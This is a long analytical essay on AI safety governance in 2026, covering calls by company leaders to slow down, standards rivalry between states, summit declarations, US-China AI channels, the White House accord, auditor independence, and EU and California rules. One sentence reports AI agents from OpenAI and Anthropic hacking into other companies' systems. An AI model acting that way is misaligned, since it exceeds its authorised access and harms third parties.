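The rival chief executives came closest to a common position on 12 September 2026. A few days earlier, an Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning about the dangers of AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling for a worldwide slowdown to let work on preventing risks keep up. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed in social media posts. The essay and the posts all appeared within nine hours, according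 to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

Amodei's beliefs seem to have changed. He wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that investing in safety was not enough without also slowing the growth of capabilities. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports his warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. In an interview with Oreskovic (2026), *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, Altman said that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside, and suggested that a coordinated plan might come soon.

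The proposals depended on companies acting together and partly on government regulation. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Donald Trump among the obstacles. Anthropic and OpenAI had been preparing to go public, though OpenAI said it would not do so that year while it worked on safety.

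Several of the companies had made similar but weaker statements earlier in 2026. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that these statements would take effect only if well-funded developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. No company had offered to stop first, and no one had specified what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

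The September calls were therefore compatible with the revised frameworks. A developer can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to promise to do so alone, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms may race even when both would rather pace. The calls suggest that the leaders agreed on the danger more than their frameworks implied, which should make a joint agreement easier. In October, Anthropic said it planned to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that accompanied the November delay, includes both voluntary steps and principles for legislation.

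### Absolute thresholds and rivals' conduct

A safety pledge is more likely to keep its force if it depends on an absolute threshold than if it depends on what rivals do. An outsider can usually tell which kind it is by checking whether the text would let the company do less if a competitor released an equally capable model with no safeguards. If so, the least careful competitor can weaken the pledge for everyone.

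Absolute thresholds do not guarantee that a pledge will last. Anthropic replaced its promise to pause before its models reached the highest levels of danger it had described, and no outsider could prevent the change. But it had to publish a new version and explain the change, so critics could see what it had given up. If a pledge instead depends on what rivals do, it can weaken without any change to its text.

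Pledges that depend on rivals also differ in what they require when a company doesn't know what its rivals are doing. A company might promise to hold back unless it can show that a competitor has gone ahead, or to hold back only once it can show that all its competitors have held back. AI developers know little about one another's unreleased models, so the first promise will usually require restraint and the second usually will not.

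## How rivalry between states divides common rules

AI developers compete across borders, so a safety pledge that is conditional on what rivals do may depend on companies in another country. Governments could ease this problem by agreeing on common rules for their own developers. They have done this for technologies such as radio and mobile phones, but states also have rivals, and no higher authority can make them keep an agreement.

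### Choosing a rule and keeping it

In *Coordination and Collaboration* (1982), the political scientist Arthur Stein distinguished two problems that common rules can solve. In a coordination problem, states want to avoid a clash, such as two radio stations broadcasting on one frequency, and several arrangements would prevent it. Once they pick one, no state gains by departing from it alone. In a collaboration problem, such as limiting arms, each state gains by breaking the rule whatever the others do, but all lose if everyone breaks it. Red, Green and Blue faced a coordination problem, while the chemical makers faced a collaboration problem.

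States with a coordination problem mainly need a place to meet and choose a common rule. If one later departs from that rule, it will usually do so openly, because it hopes to draw the others towards the rule it prefers. Arms limits pose a collaboration problem. A state that breaks one would rather hide it, so the other parties need a clear definition of a breach and some way to detect one. AI raises both problems, since agreeing on how to test a model is mostly coordination and agreeing to delay a powerful one is collaboration.

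Stephen Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that states that all want a common rule may still fight over which one, much as the modem makers did. He studied broadcasting, telecommunications, the radio spectrum and satellite observation, and concluded that power usually decided such disputes. A powerful state could choose who took part, move first, or threaten the others with losses on other issues.

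Market size is one source of bargaining power. Suppose one country has 40 per cent of a technology's users and another has 2 per cent. Under a common standard, makers in both countries can reach every user. If talks fail and each country keeps its own standard, makers in the large country can still reach 40 per cent of users, while makers in the small one can reach only 2 per cent. The small country needs the agreement more, so it will probably accept the large one's terms.

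Votes can partly offset market power. Every member of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) has one vote, and in the 1980s developing countries used theirs to reserve satellite positions that richer countries would otherwise have taken first.

Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argue in *The New Global Rulers* (2011) that a country's influence over international standards also depends on how well its own institutions fit the international bodies. ISO admits one member per country. European countries generally have one main standards body each, and these bodies work together regionally, while the United States has hundreds of competing private bodies. In Büthe and Mattli's surveys, American companies tended to hear of proposed product standards later than European companies did and had less influence on them. In accounting, where the United States has a single dominant standard setter,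 the Americans had the advantage.

This evidence predates much of China's rise in the same bodies. On Büthe and Mattli's account, China should benefit from its government's close coordination of Chinese companies, but that coordination has not always won support abroad.

### Three technical disputes

In May 2003 China issued WAPI, its own security standard for wireless networks, and planned to make it compulsory. Wi-Fi equipment used a different security method, and foreign makers would have had to work with a small group of Chinese companies that had access to WAPI's encryption. American officials protested, and Intel said it would not meet the deadline. In April 2004 China postponed the requirement indefinitely.

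China then took WAPI to ISO and its sister body for electrical standards, whose members rejected it in 2006 and approved the security method that Wi-Fi makers already used. But from 2009 Chinese regulators approved phones with Wi-Fi only if they also supported WAPI. China's market was large enough that foreign companies added WAPI to their phones. Because a phone can support both, users could still connect to ordinary Wi-Fi.

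The ITU had hoped for a single worldwide standard for third-generation mobile phones. Europe and Japan mainly backed W-CDMA, the American company Qualcomm promoted CDMA2000, and China developed TD-SCDMA. In May 2000 the ITU approved all three, and two others, as one family of standards. Every major party could say it had an international standard, but a phone built for one network might not work on another. In 2009 China licensed each of its three mobile operators to use a different standard. Hardly any operator outside China used TD-SCDMA.

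Most of the industry converged on LTE for the fourth generation of mobile networks and on a single standard for the fifth. Standards bodies from China, Europe, the United States and other countries wrote the 5G standard together in a partnership called 3GPP. Manufacturers wanted to sell the same chips everywhere. By then Chinese companies also owned many of the relevant patents, so they earned royalties from a common standard, much as US Robotics had benefited from V.90.

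In September 2019 Huawei, with Chinese mobile operators and a government ministry, proposed that the ITU develop "New IP", a replacement for the basic internet protocols. Its backers said future uses such as holographic calls would need more reliable connections. American and European critics feared it would give governments more control over users. They also objected to the venue, because governments vote at the ITU, while the IETF, which maintains the existing protocols, is open to any engineer. This was forum shopping by a state and its companies. The IETF told the ITU it saw no need for a new design, and the proposal failed to win agreement in the ITU's study groups in 2020.

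Rivalry divided these standards less than it might have, because a country that cut itself off would have lost customers, cheap equipment or access to the rest of the internet. A country that rejects common AI safety rules would not face these losses.

### What states have signed about AI

Four international summits on AI have produced statements that states could sign. None is legally binding.

| Summit | Signatories | Main promise |
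|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Work together to identify risks from frontier AI |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries, including the US but not China, and the EU | Propose thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China but not the US or UK | Make AI open, inclusive, ethical and safe |
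| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations, including the US and China | Cooperate voluntarily on trustworthy AI and wider access to it |

Ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration at Seoul, where 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The most specific promise by governments was the ministers' plan to propose risk thresholds in time for the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained none.

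More states signed as the promises became more general, so the number of signatories in New Delhi is weak evidence of growing agreement on safety. Rivalry was only one cause. France and India wanted a broader agenda than Britain had set at Bletchley, and a new US administration had taken office before the Paris summit. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, while Britain said the summit statement was too vague about global governance and national security.

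The scientific assessment of AI risks that leaders requested at Bletchley has lasted better. Bengio and colleagues published its second edition in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, and the published list of nominators includes China but not the United States. The assessment makes no policy recommendations, which probably makes it easier for rival states to support.

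National safety institutes have also changed. Britain's AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2023, became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and dropped bias and free speech from its work to concentrate on crime and national security. In June 2025 the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its duties include assessing foreign AI systems and resisting foreign regulation that the US government considers burdensome. The international network both belong to also removed "safety" from its name. China, which is not a member, formed its own association of safety researchers in 2025.

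Testing continued under the new names. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 to evaluate models before release. The next month an executive order set up a separate, voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days' access to some models before release. The order put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gave CAISI's parent agency a consultative role. An institute that also defends its country's industry may find it harder to persuade a rival that its tests are neutral.

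### Separate organisations for separate partners

In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. A year later, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it. China presented it as a way to help countries build their own AI, rather than as an exclusive club. The signatories include no Western countries and few African ones, and some participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought the initiative had more to do with appearances than commitments.

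The United States has organised its partners around supply chains through Pax Silica, an initiative covering chips, AI and rare earths. By June 2026 it had 24 signatories, including the EU. It is not a safety agreement, and participants in the same discussion questioned what it offered members. But they worried that the two projects would encourage governments to see AI policy as a choice between two camps.

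The United Nations includes both camps. All 193 members could take part in its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026. In the consultations beforehand, governments gave top priority to help with building their own AI capacity, while most other groups put safety first. Secretary-General António Guterres called on 23 November for a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

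The timetable is ambitious because Guterres' term ends on 31 December 2026 and the UN has scheduled only one more session of the dialogue, for May 2027. Voting also cannot make up for uneven participation. A UN scientific panel found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. An agreement among the other 191 UN members would cover roughly a tenth of that computing power.

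### The Paris Call and the Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together governments, AI companies and researchers to sign a statement on AI safety. The French presidency published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), and the Dutch government published the same text as a declaration the next day.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent needs. The French and Dutch copies add "verification" but are otherwise the same.

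The lists of signatories differ more. Canada's list includes six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, and notes that others can still join. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It lists nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI without explanation. Both lists include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta.

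The developers promised to disclose known risks and to build ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. They also agreed to support outside evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers. Everyone agreed to develop common methods for testing models and to share warnings about serious incidents.

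CeSIA, a French safety group, said the text lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). It sets no deadline, penalty or common limit on risk. Still, its promise of a shutdown mechanism that works during internal use is more concrete than most promises in the summit statements. Britain wants to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The G20, a group of large economies, includes both the United States and China.

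### Who writes AI standards

Engineers from the United States, China and Europe still write some AI standards together, in a joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in 2023 and describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems. China has adopted it as a national standard.

Each bloc also has its own standards bodies. The European committee, JTC 21, writes standards to support the EU's AI Act, and the first was approved in 2026. A company that follows a European standard the EU has formally accepted is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Following an American, Chinese or ISO standard doesn't give a company that presumption unless Europe adopts the standard. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes voluntary guidance, and private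 bodies write most formal standards. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, writes specifications for generative AI.

The blocs therefore recognize one another's standards only partly. They reuse parts of one another's texts through ISO, and the American institute publishes guides that show how its advice corresponds to ISO's. But no general agreement lets a developer use one bloc's safety assessment to satisfy the other two. The AI Act allows foreign assessors to carry out some safety assessments if the EU makes an agreement with their country.

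Most of these standards also concern management systems and ordinary products. A European company and a Chinese one could both follow ISO/IEC 42001 and still disagree about whether a model is too dangerous to release. The network of safety institutes has come closest to a common method for testing frontier models, but it has run joint tests without China.

### Why rivals may still agree on narrow matters

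Concern about falling behind can make a state refuse an agreement that would benefit it. Joseph Grieco expressed this in 1988 as *U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *U* is the value a state puts on an agreement, *V* is its own gain, *W* is its partner's gain, and *k* is how much it minds the difference. Suppose a rule is worth 3 to one state and 5 to its rival. If *k* is 2, the first state values the rule at −1 and refuses, even though it would gain 3. It would accept only if *k* were below 1.5. A rule worth 1 to each state is acceptable at any *k*, because neither gains more than the other.

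American officials have described AI in terms that imply a very large *k*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China getting ahead was the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

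Limits on computing power illustrate how hard it would be to reach a broad agreement. Freezing both countries' computing power at current levels, or requiring both to halve it, would leave the United States with about five times as much as China. A ceiling at China's present level would require the United States to give up about four-fifths of its own. Both governments might prefer some limit to none and still disagree about which to adopt, which would be consistent with Krasner's argument.

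A warning system is easier to accept because it helps both sides and leaves the gap between them almost unchanged. The United States and China have moved towards one in stages. In May 2026, after the two presidents met in Beijing, a Chinese spokesperson announced an AI dialogue between the two governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The United States had not issued a similar statement when the think tank CSIS wrote *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

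In September, after a summit in Washington, the US and Chinese governments both said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). The White House also described a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control (Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026)).

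The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Yet Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on keeping humans involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden had made the narrower statement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

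China's statements suggest that its interest in safety goes beyond diplomacy. In September 2025 TC260 published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists loss of human control among the risks. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, called for cooperation on catastrophic risks at a security conference in February 2026. Other motives are possible on both sides. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators said the Americans wanted talks because they feared China was gaining the upper hand. Tanner and colleagues summarised a discussion in which participants disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously without stronger evidence.

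Competition continued alongside the talks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with competition. That may be true of the agreement as he described it, because the restrictions did not make either side less able to keep it.

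A warning channel between enemies has a good precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and kept it for the rest of the Cold War. But a government can refuse to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary.

The AI channel is still only an outline. Public statements in mid-November did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel could reduce the risk that one side mistakes an accident for an attack, but it would not slow development. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead (*US and China should stay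 clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

### Cheap Chinese models and American restraint

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run the models without paying the developer. Some people argue that this makes it harder for American companies to delay their own releases. If a free model can do almost as much as a paid one, a company that delays its next model may lose customers to a competitor it cannot negotiate with. Users can also remove an open model's safeguards, so the delay might not keep a dangerous ability from criminals.

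A company's lead limits how long it can delay a release without falling behind. If the best free model is eight months behind an American company's, the company can delay its next release by six months and still be two months ahead. If the gap is four months, the same delay puts the company two months behind the free model.

As with competitor clauses, the argument is stronger for misuse than for accidents, and it does not apply to dangerous abilities that the free model lacks. Customers also consider more than price. Some will pay for reliability or technical support, and others will avoid a Chinese model for security reasons.

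American developers would benefit commercially from rules that made open models harder to publish. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that they have been warning about risk just as cheaper Chinese models erode their advantage. This commercial interest is a reason to examine the rules they propose, but their warnings could still be correct.

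Chinese openness can also change. Tanner and colleagues report that commercial pressure has led some Chinese developers to combine open models with closed ones and release them in stages. China has its own reasons to worry about criminals and terrorists using powerful models, so the two governments may be able to cooperate on this narrow subject too. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) notes that after the May summit, Bessent mentioned a protocol for keeping such models away from non-state actors. The protocol would be hard to apply to open models because nobody can recall weights people have already downloaded.

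### Relative power and verification across borders

A common rule between rival states is more likely to last if it leaves their relative power roughly unchanged. Before the states sign, an outsider can estimate the change in power by comparing each side's current share of what the rule would limit, such as computing power, with its expected share afterwards. Officials' statements about the competition give some idea of how much a change would matter to them. If they describe second place as a disaster, even a small shift may make the agreement fail.

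Verification matters most when a state would gain by cheating. If a rule only requires a common format or test method, departures are usually obvious. A limit on training or internal use is much harder to check from abroad. Satellites can photograph data centres, but they can't show what the computers inside are doing.

Open models are easier for outsiders to inspect than closed ones. In 2025 CAISI downloaded and tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek without needing access to the company's systems. A Chinese institute could not do the same with a closed American model unless the developer or the US government cooperated. Neither government could easily confirm that a human had approved the other's military decision, since an attack may look the same from outside whether or not a human approved it.

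An outsider can ask what evidence of a breach the other state could collect without the violator's help, and whether the agreement provides for inspections where that evidence would not be enough.

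## Audits, accords and laws meant to bind AI developers

A government can inspect data centres at home even if it can't inspect a rival country's, and it can penalise companies that break its rules. California and the European Union have passed laws that do some of this for AI. As of December 2026, the US federal government had mostly left oversight to the developers, although it had asked them to hire auditors. Each arrangement's effect depends on who checks compliance, which developers remain outside it and the penalty for a breach.

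### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a one-page accord at the White House with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. The accord is called both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Queenslander's *Trump signs self-policing AI accord with tech execs* (2026).

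Each company made four commitments, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes. During training and deployment, it will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team will check that these controls work and that any problems get fixed. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls. An independent committee of the company's board will receive reports from all of them.

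None of the four commitments sets a limit on risk or requires a company to hold back a model that fails an assessment. The auditors' findings go to the company's board, and the commitments don't give the government or the public a right to see them.

*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord's text, but neither company signed. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had written the draft and sent it round beforehand. Microsoft and Amazon rent computing power to other developers, so the accord lacks two companies that could have put pressure on a violator.

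The accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). But they would need to see each other's audits to do that, and the commitments don't require them to share these.

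At first the accord had no dates either. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and set some, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance.

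The AI labs' auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They may also start a month before any minimum standards exist, and the companies will write those standards themselves.

Supporters see the accord as a first step. Its text says that turning the four steps into laws or regulations may make sense over time, and both Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord "a start". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes it as in many ways a positive step, though one that leaves questions open. A company that already has an auditor would also have less reason to oppose a law requiring one, since it would lose little.

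A voluntary scheme can also make a law seem unnecessary. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) took this to mean that Sacks thought the job was done.

A developer that breaks a promise might still face legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, and a developer that advertised an audit it never had would be an obvious target. But Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that Trump left out the FTC when he named the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

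### Auditors who depend on their clients

The accord does not specify who may carry out an audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with very different assessments. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and could gain from stricter rules about who provides them, but the accord does leave this gap. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or have it examine only part of the system, and still meet the commitment.

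Suppose a developer's controls have a serious flaw, and each of five auditors would independently have a 70 per cent chance of finding it. If someone else picks the auditor, the developer has a 30 per cent chance of getting a clean report. If it can try all five and use the most favourable report, its chance rises to 83 per cent.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, tested what happens when companies no longer choose their auditors. Factories had to hire private firms to measure their pollution. Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent checks found that 59 per cent did. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings.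 These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a violating plant as compliant, and the factories then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment achieved alone. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging whether a model would deceive its users. But difficult judgements give an auditor who depends on the client more room to be lenient, so the auditor's incentives matter more for AI. The signatories could pay into a common fund and let somebody else assign the audits, which would remove much of the conflict while keeping their own auditors' technical skill.

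### A testing body modelled on FINRA

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body for testing frontier models. It would be similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

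FINRA is a private organisation funded by its members, but its power comes from federal law. It can demand documents and testimony from members and punish a refusal as a breach in itself. It can also fine, suspend or expel a firm, and bar a person from working for any member. A firm generally needs FINRA membership to trade securities for the public, so expulsion is a much heavier penalty than it would have been under Responsible Care.

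The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case brought by Alpine Securities, that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

FINRA also makes serious mistakes. A review it commissioned in 2009 found that its examiners, despite several warnings, had missed opportunities to uncover a huge fraud by the financier Allen Stanford.

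An AI body without similar legal backing could publish a failed test, but the developer could release the model anyway. If expelled, the developer would lose the body's endorsement but keep its chips, data centres and customers. Congress could change this by making membership a condition of releasing a frontier model. Government departments could also refuse to buy models that had not passed the body's tests, although a company that sells mainly to consumers might accept the lost sales.

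Cloud companies and chipmakers are the most plausible private gatekeepers, because most developers need one or the other. However, they are poor substitutes for browser makers. Google competes with many of the developers that rent its computing power, while Microsoft has invested in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic. They might go easy on a company they part-own or be too strict with its rival. If several of them agreed to cut a developer off, they could also be accused of organising an illegal boycott.

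Having few members could also be a problem for an AI body. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can expel one and lose little of its fee income. If five developers shared an AI body's costs equally, the body would lose a fifth of its income by expelling one.

SpaceX's Elon Musk suggested that developers test each other's models before release, including those of three or four leading Chinese companies. Rivals have the skill to find faults and good reason to look for them, but they also have reason to exaggerate them if a bad result would delay a competitor.

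Outside evaluators who work inside a company might get better evidence. Amodei proposed giving them "employee-like access", and a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would require frontier developers to admit them. OpenAI backed the bill in September. Evaluators inside a company could learn of a breach months before a model's release. If they were free to report it, this would shorten the delay that makes secret racing profitable in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that testers also need measurement standards, ways to report failures and rules that make companies fix them.

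### Europe's code of practice

The European Union sets legal duties and lets companies choose how to meet them. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright. Makers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce serious dangers. The Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

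A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to writing a safety framework, covering dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and usually bringing in independent evaluators. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer.

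A company that rejects the code must still obey the law behind it. Meta has to show by other means that it meets the same duties, and it may face closer questioning because it can't cite compliance with the code. This legal backing is an advantage over the White House accord, which imposes no duties on Microsoft or Amazon.

For the first year, the European Commission could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a developer. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

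A developer with yearly revenue of €20 billion, a fifth of it from the EU, would face a maximum fine of €600 million, or 3 per cent of worldwide revenue. Losing its European customers for three months would cost it about €1 billion, so the power to withdraw a model may be the stronger threat. But that power is harder to use, because many European businesses might depend on the model, just as many websites depended on Symantec's certificates, and the US government might retaliate.

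The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption's limits are open to dispute, because the duty to assess systemic risk covers a model's development as well as its release. If the exemption applied to a model that a company used only internally, the Commission would have trouble acting on some of the dangers that most worry researchers.

### California's SB 53

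California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, gives legal force to the frameworks that developers already publish. Large developers must write, publish and follow a framework. They must publish the new version within 30 days of making an important change and explain why they made it. The law also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report serious dangers.

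| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest duties apply to | Makers of models above 10²⁵ training calculations | Developers with revenue over $500 million and a model above 10²⁶ |
| Who enforces them | European Commission | State attorney general |
| Time to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
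| Maximum fine | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
| Power to withdraw a model | Yes | No |

SB 53 doesn't require outside audits, so the attorney general has to rely largely on incident reports, published documents and employees who speak up. SB 1047, which would have required outside audits, passed the state legislature in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A fine of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold, and 0.005 per cent for one with revenue of $20 billion. If a breach would earn a company $100 million, fines would not deter it unless the state could prove about a hundred separate violations, though bad publicity from a state lawsuit might cost the company more than the fines.

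Because SB 53 enforces whatever a company has promised, it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer whose framework required an unconditional pause would break the law by carrying on, but one whose framework waived the pause once a careless rival had moved first could then carry on legally. A company that weakens its framework must publish and justify the new version, but the state can't reject it for being weak.

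### Bills in Congress

A federal law could set a minimum standard that developers could not revise themselves. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on developers, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections.

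Other bills also struggled. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, promised to keep trying after a Republican objection blocked his safety bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Trump's opposition to regulation made agreement harder, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

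Developers have not opposed all federal rules. In June OpenAI published its own proposal, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which argues that the government has abilities no company can match, such as access to classified intelligence. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that the proposal appeared alongside a bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act. A developer can sincerely want one national rule and also hope it will replace stricter state ones.

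A federal law that replaced SB 53 would strengthen enforcement if it gave an agency access to models and the power to block them. If Congress instead overrode state laws with something like the White House accord, developers would lose the few legal penalties they now face for breaking their frameworks.

### Antitrust law and joint restraint

Developers that want to slow down together may hesitate because agreements between competitors can violate American antitrust law. Courts condemn some, such as price fixing, without considering their benefits. For most others, courts weigh the benefits against the harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason.

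*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains why a joint pause is a hard case under antitrust law. Developers might agree that if one of them finds a dangerous capability, all of them will stop work on that type of model until they have adequate safeguards. That is an agreement to limit what they produce, which is a classic sign of a cartel. OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and assist it could raise the same problem, because although a company can stop competing on its own, it can hardly assist a rival without some kind of agreement.

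Even a small risk of losing in court can discourage developers from cooperating, because private plaintiffs can win three times their losses. If a court found that an illegal pause had cost customers $200 million, the developers could owe $600 million. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may be why OpenAI and Anthropic used only models that were already public when they tested each other's models in 2025, but a wish to protect trade secrets would explain it equally well.

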